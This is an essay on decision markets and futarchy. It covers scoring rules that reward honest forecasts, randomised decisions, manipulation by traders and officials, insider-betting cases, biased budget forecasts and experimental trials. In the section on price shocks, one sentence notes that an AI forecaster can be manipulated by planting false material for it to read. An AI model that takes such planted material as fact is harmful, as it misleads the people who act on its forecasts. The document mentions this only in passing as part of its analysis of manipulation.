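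The trader can do better by correcting the forecast for B to 75% and falsely lowering the forecast for A to 70%. The government then passes B, the worse bill, and the trader expects to earn (0.75 − 0.30)² = 0.2025, about 2,000 times as much. Nobody scores the false forecast for A, because A doesn't pass.

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm first analysed this incentive formally in 2010. According to *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011), they showed that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts in a decision market where the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

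Other traders provide some protection. If somebody raises A back to 80% before the close, the government passes A, and the manipulator expects to lose 0.0099 for moving A's price the wrong way. The trader who corrects the price expects to gain 0.01. But the manipulator can wait until the last minute to trade, and lying pays better than honesty unless a correction is more than 95% likely.

Manipulating forecasts doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated learning programs that received private clues about two urns and took turns revising a shared forecast of which urn was the desirable type. When the urn with the better forecast was always chosen, the programs learned to manipulate the forecast, but the choices were often surprisingly good. When the choice was partly random and the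 payments were adjusted for that randomness, the programs quickly learned to report accurately.

### Dividing the payment by the chance

Chen and colleagues worked out what those payments must look like. Every option needs some chance of being chosen, and the payment for a forecast is the ordinary score divided by the chance of the option that the government took. If option *a* has a chance *d*ₐ and its forecast has an expected score *s*ₐ, the forecaster expects

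Σ *d*ₐ × (*s*ₐ / *d*ₐ) = Σ *s*ₐ.

Each option's chance of being chosen cancels out of the forecaster's expected payment, which is the same as if the government could try every option and score every forecast. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering the choice.

In the example, suppose the government passes the better-looking bill 99% of the time and the other bill 1% of the time. The table shows what the trader expects to earn:

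| | Honest forecasts | Talking A down to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking bill always passes, ordinary payments | 0.0001 | 0.2025 |
| It passes 99% of the time, ordinary payments | 0.0021 | 0.2004 |
| It passes 99% of the time, payments divided by the chance | 0.2026 | 0.1926 |

The lottery alone achieves very little, because with ordinary payments honesty would pay better than lying only if the worse-looking bill passed nearly half the time. Once the payments change, correcting the forecast for B earns 0.2025 whichever bill ranks higher, and lying about A loses 0.0099.

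Chen and colleagues also prove that no other method can guarantee honest reporting. Their argument, which resembles Dynomight's later proof about refunds, is that no payment formula can reveal what a forecaster believes about an option that has no chance of being chosen.

These payments can also remove decision selection bias. In the first stimulus example, officials acted on a private warning of recession, so traders forecast unemployment of 7.6% with the bill and 5.4% without it. Suppose a coin toss now settles 5% of these decisions. If all bets count equally, the forecasts barely change, to about 7.5% and 5.5%. But the bill now has a 97.5% chance of passing after a warning and a 2.5% chance otherwise. If the exchange divides each bet by the probability of the actual decision, a bet on the bill counts 40 times over when the bill passes without a warning. The forecasts then become 6% and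 7%, the correct causal figures. This works only if officials truthfully announce the odds after trading closes, which reveals whether they had a warning.

The guarantee assumes that forecasters care only about their average earnings and have no other stake in the decision. It also applies to each forecast separately, so a trader who plans to trade several times might still mislead others early and profit from correcting them later.

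### What honest forecasts cost

Suppose the sponsor pays $100,000 for each point of Brier score. A trader who moves the forecast for B from 30% to 75% would ordinarily win $42,750 if unemployment fell below 5%, and lose $47,250 if it didn't. If B has only a 1% chance of passing, these sums become about $4.3 million and $4.7 million. The trader's expected profit is still $20,250, but few experts could put up $4.7 million to earn it.

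The payments grow without limit as a policy's chance of passing shrinks. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the budget first and using it to work out the smallest chance the sponsor can offer. A sponsor who could pay at most $1 million for the forecast of B would have to give B at least a 4.3% chance of passing, and could give A the remaining chance.

The government must also be willing to take an option that it thinks is worse. With the two stimulus bills, a 1% lottery lowers the chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points on average. But if the alternative is to let a major bank collapse, even a 1% chance of having to do so may be too high. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes the same obstacle for construction projects and loans.

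Traders also have to believe that the government will obey the lottery. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two software developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior". A minister who had drawn the worse bill would be under great pressure to draw again. If traders thought there was only an even chance that the government would honour such a draw, honest forecasts in the example would earn about 0.10 and understating A's prospects would earn about 0.20, so lying would again be more profitable.

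The government faces this temptation even earlier, when it designs the rule. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a decision maker who chooses both the score and the rule for approving proposals. It finds that the approval rule that is best for the decision maker also removes the incentive to report honestly.

### Rejecting one accepted change in twenty

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes holding the lottery only for changes that have already won approval. A futarchy would reject, say, 5% of them at random. He argues that skipping a change the government was going to make does much less harm than making one it was going to reject. Random adoption would also encourage every interest group to submit its favourite policy in the hope that it would be picked.

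In the stimulus example, the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random. If officials reject 5% of the bills they would otherwise have passed, forecast unemployment without the bill rises only from 5.4% to about 5.6%, because most rejections still happen when there is no warning. If the exchange instead settles that market only when the lottery rejects the bill, traders know that their bets count only if officials had a warning, so they forecast 8.6%. The forecast with the bill, which is also conditional on a warning, is still 7.6%, so the comparison correctly shows that the bill lowers unemployment by one percentage point.

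Hanson acknowledges that his plan could leave the price for adopting a change biased. The bias matters less under the reader's amendment, because both prices are then for changes that have won approval.

Proposals that fail to win approval are a bigger problem because the lottery never adopts them, so bets on their success never count. A trader could still block a good bill with a false forecast that nobody will score. Rejection is also not always the cautious choice. If a vaccination programme is about to expire, rejecting the bill to renew it is a more drastic change than passing it.

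An earlier version of Hanson's idea treats both options alike. The government rolls two dice, and if both show a one, it tosses a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders bet on what will happen under each option if the coin decides. Because the result of a coin toss is unrelated to the state of the economy, their prices estimate the policy's effects. On average, the government makes a random change only once in 72 decisions. But a bet counts only if both dice show a one and the coin toss then selects the option the bet covers, so the exchange refunds 71 of every 72 bets.

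### Shares that cap a trader's loss

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) deals with the large deposits by selling shares without refunds. For example, a share in bill B's success pays $100 if B passes and unemployment falls below 5%, and nothing otherwise. If B has a 1% chance of passing, a trader who thinks it has a 75% chance of success if it passes values the share at 0.01 × 0.75 × $100, or 75 cents, and would buy it for 30 cents.

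The trader can lose at most the 30 cents, but loses it whenever A passes, which is 99% of the time. An honest forecast is therefore something like a lottery ticket with good odds.

The design moves the risk to the sponsor. The sponsor's possible loss is unlimited because traders can buy any number of shares in one option and none in the others. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk. The insurers would presumably charge for it, and they would need enough capital to pay out $100 on shares that had sold for 30 cents.

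### Forecasting something other than the outcome

The lottery is necessary because nobody can observe the result of a bill that didn't pass. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the lottery by scoring forecasts against something everyone can observe whichever option wins.

For example, a finance ministry might privately commission a study of each stimulus bill. Suppose the study is favourable two-thirds of the time if the bill would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. Traders forecast whether each study is favourable, and the ministry pays them according to the findings. A trader who gives bill A an 80% chance of success should forecast a favourable study with a probability of

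0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60%.

For bill B, with a 75% chance, the answer is about 58%. The ministry can work backwards from 60% and 58% to the chances of success, combine them with its own findings and always pass the better bill. Traders can't gain by steering the choice because their pay doesn't depend on which bill passes.

Under this scheme, the gap between the bills shrinks from 5 points to less than 2, so traders earn much less for distinguishing between them. The ministry must also know how reliable its studies are, and the studies' errors must be independent of the traders' errors. If everyone knows that the ministry's economists always favour road building, for example, traders earn money by predicting that preference. Leaks would also ruin the scheme. If the government has no information of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest recruiting an adviser and asking the other forecasters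 to predict what the adviser knows, which works only if the adviser doesn't collude with them.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) still scores forecasts against the real outcome, but proposes paying each forecaster their own score minus their rival's. If both know that B has a 75% chance, neither gains by steering the government towards B, because the rival will score just as well on it. The paper proves that two forecasters can have good reason to be honest under this rule, even if the government always takes the option with the best average forecast. This protection weakens when one forecaster knows more than the other. For example, a trader whose rival still put B at 30% could again earn 0.2025 by getting B chosen.

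### Paying an adviser a share of the result

A government might instead ask one expert to recommend a bill and forecast its result. Grading the forecast by its accuracy would be a mistake, because the expert could score better by recommending a worse bill. Under the Brier score, an expert who recommends a bill with an 80% chance of success expects a penalty of 0.16, but could avoid any penalty by recommending a bill that is certain to fail and forecasting failure.

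Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020) that the way to avoid this is to pay the expert a share of the result. If the government's aim is the welfare measure *W*, each share might pay *W* dollars. The expert then wants *W* to be as high as possible and recommends the policy they expect to raise it most. The government can also learn what value of *W* the expert expects by offering more shares at gradually rising prices. An expert who expects *W* to be 0.62 will buy every share priced below 62 cents and then stop.

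Rewarding an expert for the best recommendation requires no lottery, but the government learns much less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such payments can't also reward honesty about anything except the expected value of the recommended option. The expert has no incentive to be accurate about how risky that option is or how the alternatives would turn out. Ministers who disagreed with the recommendation would have no reliable figures for comparing the bills.

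Their method extends to several experts, but none of them may bet against the result, because someone who profits when *W* is low has a reason to recommend a bad policy. Ordinary markets depend on sellers to bring down prices that are too high, so a market that bans them is much less able to correct overly optimistic forecasts.

The shares must also pay enough to outweigh anything else the expert could gain from the decision. If a bill would lower *W* by 0.02 but earn the expert $10 million, the shares would have to pay more than $500 million per full point of *W* to make honesty more profitable.

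### The Pork, Inc. objection

Critics of random decisions illustrate the problem of outside interests with two firms competing for a public contract. Honest Little Guy would do the better job, but Pork, Inc. has more money. The government awards 1% of its contracts by coin toss, and only those awards settle bets. For the other 99%, officials look at the betting prices and choose the firm with the higher one 80% of the time.

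If Pork keeps its own price on top, officials choose it with a probability of 0.99 × 0.8 = 79.2%. Its bets count only if the coin toss favours it, which has a probability of 0.5%. If the contract is worth *V* and Pork would lose *L* when its bets count, it breaks even when

0.792*V* = 0.005*L*, or *L* ≈ 158*V*.

For a $10 million contract, Pork could risk losing nearly $1.6 billion.

The figure is somewhat too high, because officials who choose the lower-priced firm 20% of the time would sometimes have chosen Pork anyway. Counting only the extra projects that Pork wins lowers the ratio to about 119. But Pork wouldn't usually lose its whole stake. Suppose it has a 60% chance of completing the project on time and buys contracts on its own success at 70 cents. It then loses, on average, only a seventh of what it spends. At the original break-even point, it could spend about $11 billion on these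 contracts.

Normally, other traders would sell to Pork at 70 cents. Here the bet counts in only 0.5% of cases, so a seller who expects to gain 10 cents when it counts expects to gain 0.05 cents overall. The seller also has to deposit 30 cents to cover a possible loss, and that deposit would earn as much in about two weeks in a savings account paying 4% a year.

Dividing payments by the chance (here, multiplying them by 200) doesn't solve this if bets are still refundable. The seller's expected gain rises to 10 cents, but the deposit rises from 30 cents to $60, so the return on the deposit is the same. A trader with that much money could already have placed a bet 200 times as large. Pork can also still risk the same amount.

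Without refunds on shares, Pork now loses a seventh of its spending on average, so a $10 million contract would justify spending about $55 million on shares. An honest trader could pay 30 cents for a share that pays $200 if the coin toss picks Pork and Pork finishes late. The share is worth 40 cents on average, so the expected profit is a third of the price. But it pays out only 0.2% of the time, so the trader would have to buy such shares in about 350 separate markets to have an even chance of winning at least once.

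Payments scaled this way could bring back investment funds that spread their money over hundreds of decisions, as long as a sponsor or insurer could cover the prizes. They would do less to attract a local engineer who knows a lot about one contract.

The objection is also weaker if the government follows Chen and colleagues more closely by using fixed odds and counting bets however it makes the decision. Backers who inflated the price of a pork-barrel project would then pay for doing so almost every time the project won.

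Even so, Pork would accept an expected loss of up to $7.9 million to win the contract. If the sponsor runs a Brier market, moving the price from 60% to 70% costs Pork only 1% of the sum at stake, so the sponsor would have to stake about $790 million to deter Pork. That would be absurd for a $10 million contract, though perhaps reasonable for a major national policy.

In *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, Monroe and Waggoner (2024) are more optimistic about groups in which each person has only a small stake. In their scheme, the same people forecast a project's effect on outsiders and then vote on it by paying for votes. Every project keeps some chance of winning, and the scheme divides forecast payments by that chance, so nobody can raise their expected forecasting reward by changing their votes. With two projects, the outcome approaches the best possible as the total benefit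 grows relative to any one person's stake. Pork-barrel spending is nearly the opposite case, because a single firm receives most of the gain.

If the government knows how much an expert would gain from each option, it can offset that gain. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designs scoring rules that do this. But firms bidding for contracts are unlikely to reveal their gains honestly. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) finds that a firm that doesn't know an expert's stake has to pay extra for truthful forecasts, even if it can approve projects at random.

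### Comparison with a randomised trial

A government willing to make random decisions could test the policy without needing a forecast. It could introduce a job-training scheme in districts chosen by lottery, then compare unemployment there with unemployment in the other districts. A contractor couldn't change the result by buying shares.

A single national lottery provides much weaker evidence than a trial. If the draw rejects a stimulus bill and unemployment rises, many other things could be the cause. The draw is useful mainly because it gives traders a reason to report what they already know. A trial can discover an effect that nobody knew about, but it needs many cases. If the standard deviation of unemployment across districts is about 2 percentage points, a trial would need roughly 63 districts with the scheme and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect.

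Trials have limits too. A government can't set different interest rates in different towns or sign a treaty in half the country. Stimulus spending in one district also creates jobs in the next, which makes the two harder to compare. And testing a policy's effects over ten years takes ten years, while a market can give an estimate before the government decides.

A government could combine the two methods for policies it can test locally. Traders would bet on the results of many possible trials, and the government would run a few of them. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar arrangement for checking published research. A DARPA programme wanted confidence scores for claims from about 3,000 social science papers but could afford only around 250 replications. Under the simplest version of the paper's rule, every study would have a 5% chance of selection,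 and bets on the selected studies would pay 20 times the usual amount.

A lottery is much easier to accept here, because repeating an unpromising study wastes some money but does little other harm. The same is true of many small pilot schemes. A government with a hundred proposals for training schemes could run trials of five, chosen at random, and use the market's forecasts to compare the other ninety-five. Those forecasts would estimate each scheme's causal effect, because the contracts would pay according to the measured difference between districts with and without the scheme.

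## Manipulation by traders, officials and interested parties

A construction firm that would profit from a road-building bill can try to raise the bill's price in the market. A minister can bet on the bill and then vote whichever way makes the bet pay. After the bill passes, anyone with money at stake can try to change the unemployment figure used to settle the bets. The first attack targets the price, the second the decision, and the third the outcome or its measurement. A defence against one may not stop the others.

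### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Defenders of prediction markets argue that manipulation gives other traders a chance to profit by correcting the price. If a contract is worth 60 cents and the construction firm bids it up to 70, anyone who knows what it is worth can sell to the firm and expect to make 10 cents. As the firm spends more, other traders can earn more by working out what the contract is worth.

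Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, turn this into a theory by adding a manipulator to a standard model of trading that goes back to the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's basic model, one trader knows what a contract is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and dealers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The informed trader's expected profit is

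½ × *σ*ᵥ × *σ*ᵤ,

where *σ*ᵥ is the standard deviation of the contract's value and *σ*ᵤ is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. Suppose *σ*ᵥ is 10 cents and uninformed orders vary by 1,000 contracts. The informed trader then expects to make $50. If it costs $200 to investigate the bill, nobody will bother, and the price will typically be wrong by about 10 cents. Now suppose a manipulator's unpredictable orders raise *σ*ᵤ to 5,000 contracts. The expected profit rises to $250, somebody investigates, and the typical error falls to about 7 cents.

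This works only if the manipulator's orders are unpredictable. If other traders know that the firm will push the price up by 10 cents, they allow for it. Hanson and Oprea find that the manipulator's average target price has no effect on prices, but that greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

The argument also holds only if some traders can learn the truth and have enough money to act on it. In a decision market, they must also expect that their bets won't be refunded. Pork, Inc. could overwhelm honest traders because the exchange refunded nearly all their bets.

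### Experiments with paid manipulators

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested the effect of manipulation in a laboratory market. Traders bought and sold an asset of uncertain value, and the experimenters paid some of them a bonus that depended on the median trading price. The bonus didn't make prices less accurate. Traders without the bonus expected biased offers and changed the prices at which they were willing to trade.

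Manipulation did more damage in later experiments. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) added forecasters who watched the trading and then made costly investments. Prices helped the forecasters when there were no manipulators, but contained no useful information when there were. Inexperienced forecasters' predictions then tended to be in the wrong direction.

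The most detailed evidence on how decision-makers react comes from Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*. They ran 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight traders, four "managers" and 14 rounds of trading. In each round, one of three possible states was true. The experimenters ruled out one false state for half the traders and the other false state for the rest, so the traders could know the true state only by combining their information. The traders had two minutes to trade three contracts, one for each state.

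The managers saw the transaction prices and voted on four policies. Each manager earned 400 units if the group chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if it chose either of the two that didn't match, and earned 100 if it chose the status quo. In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who would receive 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state the manipulators knew to be false. In half the sessions, everyone learned before each round whether it had manipulators. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance it did.

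| | Highest price pointed to the right policy | Votes for the highest-priced policy | Right policy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 58% | 43% |

Suspicion alone did a good deal of harm. Prices in the second row were as reliable as those in the first, and a manager who always voted for the highest-priced policy would have earned 374 units a round. The managers' actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less.

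When manipulators were present, prices were still worth following on average, but the managers often voted against what the prices indicated and did worse than if they had always chosen the status quo. They could have used the gap between the two highest prices as a guide. In rounds with manipulators where the highest price was at least four times the second-highest, the highest price indicated the right policy 25 times out of 28.

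These results offer some support for a binding rule. In the sessions where nobody announced whether there were manipulators, always adopting the highest-priced policy would have earned managers 242 units a round, compared with 100 from the status quo. A government that treats market prices only as advice may fail to act on accurate prices because it can't tell them from inaccurate ones.

But a binding rule would also make manipulation more profitable, and the experiment probably makes the market look harder to manipulate than it would be in practice. The two manipulators had no more money than anyone else. Honest traders had an unusually strong reason to correct the price, because they stood to gain 400 units from the right policy, far more than they could make by trading. Even so, manipulators averaged more than 600 units in the rounds where they were active. They would have earned about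 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly. Their losses on the contracts were small compared with their gains from the policy.

### Price shocks in existing markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, moved the price at random in 817 existing markets and then recorded prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later, so other traders had not quickly corrected the changes.

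A manipulator who wants a bill passed needs to keep the price wrong only until the vote, or for two weeks under Hanson's rule for adopting proposals. However, no policy depended on the price in these markets, and traders perhaps had little reason to watch it closely. A market that decided a national law would attract far more attention.

Rasooly and Rozzi also found that markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading or an outside source of probability estimates. Markets on presidential elections have all three. A market on how a new licensing law will affect employment might have none, and one of the main reasons to open such a market is that good outside estimates are lacking. Blockchain organisations that already govern themselves by token votes and conditional markets have faced attacks of this kind. Someone can also manipulate an AI forecaster by planting false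 material for it to read.

### Officials who bet on their own decisions

An official with a casting vote can profit without needing to move the price. In the earlier example of two stimulus bills, the tax cut has an 80% chance of success and the road-building program has a 75% chance, but the market prices the road-building program at 30%. The official buys 100,000 contracts on the program's success, paying an average of 50 cents each as the price rises, and then votes for it. The expected profit is $25,000. If the vote goes the other way, the exchange refunds the bets.

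Futarchy would prevent this kind of manipulation, since market prices determine the policy and no official has a casting vote. It remains possible when markets are only advisory, and in ordinary prediction markets on what a government will do, where an official can buy contracts on an unlikely decision and then make it.

The best-known case so far concerns someone who allegedly knew about a decision but didn't make it. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an army special forces soldier, over bets on the exchange Polymarket. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, Van Dyke helped plan the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January. Prosecutors allege that he staked about $33,000 on roughly 13 bets in the days before the raid and made about $410,000. He allegedly bet, among other things,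 that US forces would be in Venezuela and Maduro out of power by the end of January.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that jury selection was due to begin on 7 December. His lawyers suggest he could have relied on public information and that the military's policy on such bets was unclear at the time.

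A week after the charges, the Senate voted unanimously to ban its members from prediction markets, with immediate effect (Jalonick 2026, *Senate bans members and staff from betting in prediction markets*). An amendment extended the ban to the Senate's officers and employees (Office of Senator Alex Padilla, *Senate Adopts Padilla Amendment to Resolution Prohibiting Senators from Betting*).

The House of Representatives has moved more slowly. A bill introduced in June would stop members of Congress from betting on policy and elections (Revell, 2026, *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*). A House committee approved a partial ban later that month (Roll Call, 2026, *House panel advances partial prediction market ban*). In December, two House Democrats announced a bill that would also cover the president and Supreme Court justices (Tupikova, 2026, *Crow,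 Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets*).

Kalshi and Polymarket have added their own rules, which now bar politicians from trading on their own campaigns. Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, reports that Kalshi has also fined and suspended three candidates for federal office who had bet on their own races. A federal rule covered in Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. This should make enforcement easier.

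### Hanson's objection to the bans

Hanson thinks the bans are a mistake. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg, because a market exists to inform decisions and insiders make its prices more accurate. He accepts that organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but objects to a general duty on everyone to help keep them. Society lets journalists publish what organisations would rather hide, so he argues that any law that stops government employees from trading on prediction markets should, by the same logic, stop them from talking to reporters.

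The comparison works better for people who know about a decision than for people who make it. An official who leaks a plan to a reporter usually gains little if the plan goes ahead, but the official with 100,000 contracts on the road-building bill has a reason to pass the worse bill. A ban on such bets guards against that incentive as well as protecting confidential information.

Still, the bans conflict with one of Hanson's main remedies for decision selection bias in conditional markets, which is to let people with officials' private information trade. In the first stimulus example, a ban that covered staff as well as politicians would keep out the people whose trades could bring the officials' recession warning into the price.

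Barring insiders from trading may do less harm than it seems. Insiders correct the bias only by moving the price, and everyone can see from the move that somebody knows something. If the government can tolerate that, it can usually tolerate publishing the warning, which corrects the bias more reliably. If it can't publish, as with a military raid, it can't safely let insiders trade either. A jump in the price of the "US forces in Venezuela" contract could have warned Maduro.

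Hanson's case is strongest for knowledge that superiors don't want to hear. A junior engineer may know that a road project is two years behind schedule while the department's published plan still shows it on time. Nobody is going to publish the engineer's view, but the engineer could make money by betting on it in a market. A government could let staff with no say in a decision make small bets on its results under their own names, and ban bets by the people who make the decision. The Senate's rule doesn't distinguish between senators and their staff in this way.

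### Changing the outcome or the reading

Traders can also make their bets come true. A contractor that has bet against a road project can delay it, and a minister who opposed a job-training scheme can leave it short of staff. Anyone who bets that a policy will fail has a reason to make it fail, although most such traders have no means of doing so.

It may be easier to alter the measurement that settles a bet. Servan-Schreiber noted that the betting scandals of 2026 included doctored temperature readings. Bettors have also threatened journalists whose reports would settle a bet. In both cases, a large sum depended on a single instrument or reporter that outsiders could reach.

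How much a trader can gain by manipulating a published figure depends on how the contract pays. Suppose a trader holds a million contracts that each pay $1 if unemployment is below 5%. A published figure of 4.9% instead of 5.0% is then worth $1 million to the trader. If each contract instead paid 10 cents for every percentage point of unemployment, the same difference would change the total payout by only $10,000. Hanson's welfare contracts pay in proportion to *W*, so in this respect they are safer than contracts that pay on a threshold.

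A trader would find it hard to falsify a national unemployment rate, which comes from a survey of many thousands of households, but the government that runs the survey would not. From 2007, Argentina's government interfered with its statistics institute, which then reported inflation well below private estimates. Holders of inflation-linked government bonds received less as a result, and the International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013. President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, and alleged without evidence that the figures were rigged.

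Under futarchy, the published value of *W* would settle every bet on national policy, so control of the statistics office would become much more valuable. Traders who expected the government to inflate *W* would bet on the inflated figure. A bill that gave ministers more power over the statisticians could then win in the market because it would raise the reported number.

### Bills written to suit a forecast

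Governments have tied decisions to official forecasts for decades, and politicians have learned to work around them without trading in a market. In the United States, the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what each bill would cost, usually over ten years. Under a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, a bill may not add to deficits after the period it covers, and Congress often limits its cost within that period.

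Suppose a tax cut costs $200 billion a year and the limit on its ten-year cost is $1.5 trillion. A permanent cut would exceed the limit by $500 billion, but one that expires after seven and a half years would meet it exactly. Its sponsors can expect that a later Congress won't dare to let taxes go up.

Congress has done roughly this twice. The 2001 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2010, and most of the 2017 cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025. In both cases, Congress later made most of the cuts permanent. In 2025, the Senate measured the cost of extending the 2017 cuts against a baseline that assumed they would continue, so the extension appeared to cost nothing. The CBO, using its usual method, estimated that the whole law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

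The CBO's forecast for each of these bills could be an accurate estimate of a law that nobody expected to stay as written. Prediction markets would have the same weakness. If contracts on a central bank's decision pay according to results over the next forty quarters, as in Hanson's example, policymakers can gain by delaying harm until the forty-first. His welfare measure avoids a cut-off by averaging over the whole future, but somebody still has to settle the bets long before all of it has happened.

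British chancellors have had a similar opportunity, because their fiscal rules apply to forecasts for a year still some way off. For more than a decade after 2011, official plans included rises in fuel duty in line with inflation, but chancellors kept cancelling them when they came due. The planned rises made the forecast for later years look better, but the government never collected the money. Chancellors could also pencil in tight spending limits for years after the next election without saying which services they would cut.

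### Optimistic budget forecasts

A government that makes its own forecasts can also bias them. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was greater during booms, when ministers could most easily claim that growth would continue.

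Part of this could be bad luck, since hardly any forecaster foresaw the financial crisis of 2008. But Frankel found that the bias was worse in countries subject to the eurozone's budget rules, which were supposed to limit deficits to 3% of GDP. In a later paper, he and Jesse Schreger found that eurozone governments were especially optimistic when their deficit was already above the limit, and tended to forecast a rapid improvement that didn't arrive. Bad luck doesn't easily explain why the errors were largest where an honest forecast would have forced a government to raise taxes or cut spending.

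The eurozone case is probably the best evidence of what happens when a decision depends on a forecast, because it covers many countries and real budgets. But the forecasters worked for the people the rule was meant to restrain, which is a worse arrangement than an open market. An AI forecaster that a finance ministry commissions, configures and can replace would be closer to the eurozone case than to a market.

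### What independent forecasting bodies changed

Several countries have taken budget forecasts away from ministers. Since the early 2000s, Chile has used panels of outside experts to estimate the economy's trend output and the long-run price of copper, a major source of government revenue. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms. The government ran surpluses from 2004 to 2008, during a copper boom, and could draw on them in the recession that followed. Frankel and Schreger also found less bias in eurozone countries where an independent body provided the budget forecasts. Countries that set up such bodies may already have been more careful with money, so the bodies may not explain all of the difference.

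Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to make the forecasts that chancellors had previously controlled. A chancellor can no longer choose a convenient growth rate, but ministers can still influence the forecasts because the OBR must base them on the government's stated policy. The fuel duty rises and the vague spending limits therefore stayed in the forecasts. The OBR publicly doubted these plans but couldn't replace them with its own guess.

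Ministers could also choose not to request a forecast. In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and the price of British government bonds fell sharply. A law passed in 2024 allows the OBR to publish its own assessment if a government announces large tax or spending measures without one. Similarly, someone other than the minister would need the power to open a decision market and write its contracts. Otherwise, officials who expected a bad price could make the decision before trading began.

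## What trials of decision markets have found

No government appears to have acted on a decision market. The evidence comes from trials with laboratory volunteers, employees of a car company and organisations that manage cryptocurrency. Their decisions were much smaller than a stimulus bill, and most of the results were visible within weeks.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer and can check whether traders' prices lead to it. In *Improving decisions with market information*, Dianat and Siemroth (2021) gave "workers" information about a project's state and let them trade on it. A "manager" then made a decision whose success depended on that state. The experiment compared two market designs, and in theory the manager should have learned more from one than the other.

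Managers made worse decisions with the theoretically better design. When the experimenters advised participants on how the market was meant to work, decisions improved and the two designs did about equally well, although the theoretically better one had fewer pricing errors. A government would have to give such advice to the general public, which would not be easy because it would have to explain why payments are divided by the odds of a lottery.

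ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, tested decision rules at Massey University in New Zealand. Participants received private clues about urns. They traded first in a prediction market on one urn, then in a decision market on two, where a decision rule used the prices to select an urn. Final prices followed the clues, so the markets combined private information. They combined it better when the decision rule gave traders a reason to be honest, as the theory of Chen and colleagues implies. ElKashef found no evidence that participants' personal characteristics affected price accuracy.

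ElKashef presents the experiment as a proof of principle. The field needed one because, until shortly before, only two experiments on decision markets had been published, and they had pointed to problems with combining information.

In the two new experiments, the workers had real information about the project, and the clues about the urns were informative by design. This leaves out the hardest part of forecasting for a government, since perhaps nobody has an equally good clue about what a stimulus bill will do to unemployment in two years. A decision-maker may also ignore good prices, as some managers did in the experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan when they merely suspected manipulation.

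### Ford's markets on car features

Ford ran markets in which employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design bet on possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. A contract paid out if a focus group showed enough interest in the feature at a stated price. The rewards were small, with several $100 gift certificates given out by lottery.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that these markets overpriced features trading below about 70 cents. Features with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the required level of interest. Prices for the most popular features were fairly accurate.

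One possible reason is that Ford's software started every price at 50 cents, and too few people traded to bring down the prices that were too high. But the pattern was much the same after the first 25, 50 or 100 trades in each feature. Another possible reason is that employees were too optimistic about their company's ideas. At Google, which also ran internal markets, people working on a project and their friends were more likely than others to bet on its success.

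Decision selection bias, the explanation considered earlier, is possible only if Ford left some features untested and cancelled the bets on them. Ford later indicated that this might have happened, but according to the 2013 draft, the company eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never cancelled a bet. The draft reported an optimism bias at both Ford and Google, but the summary of the published version, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), mentions one only at Google.

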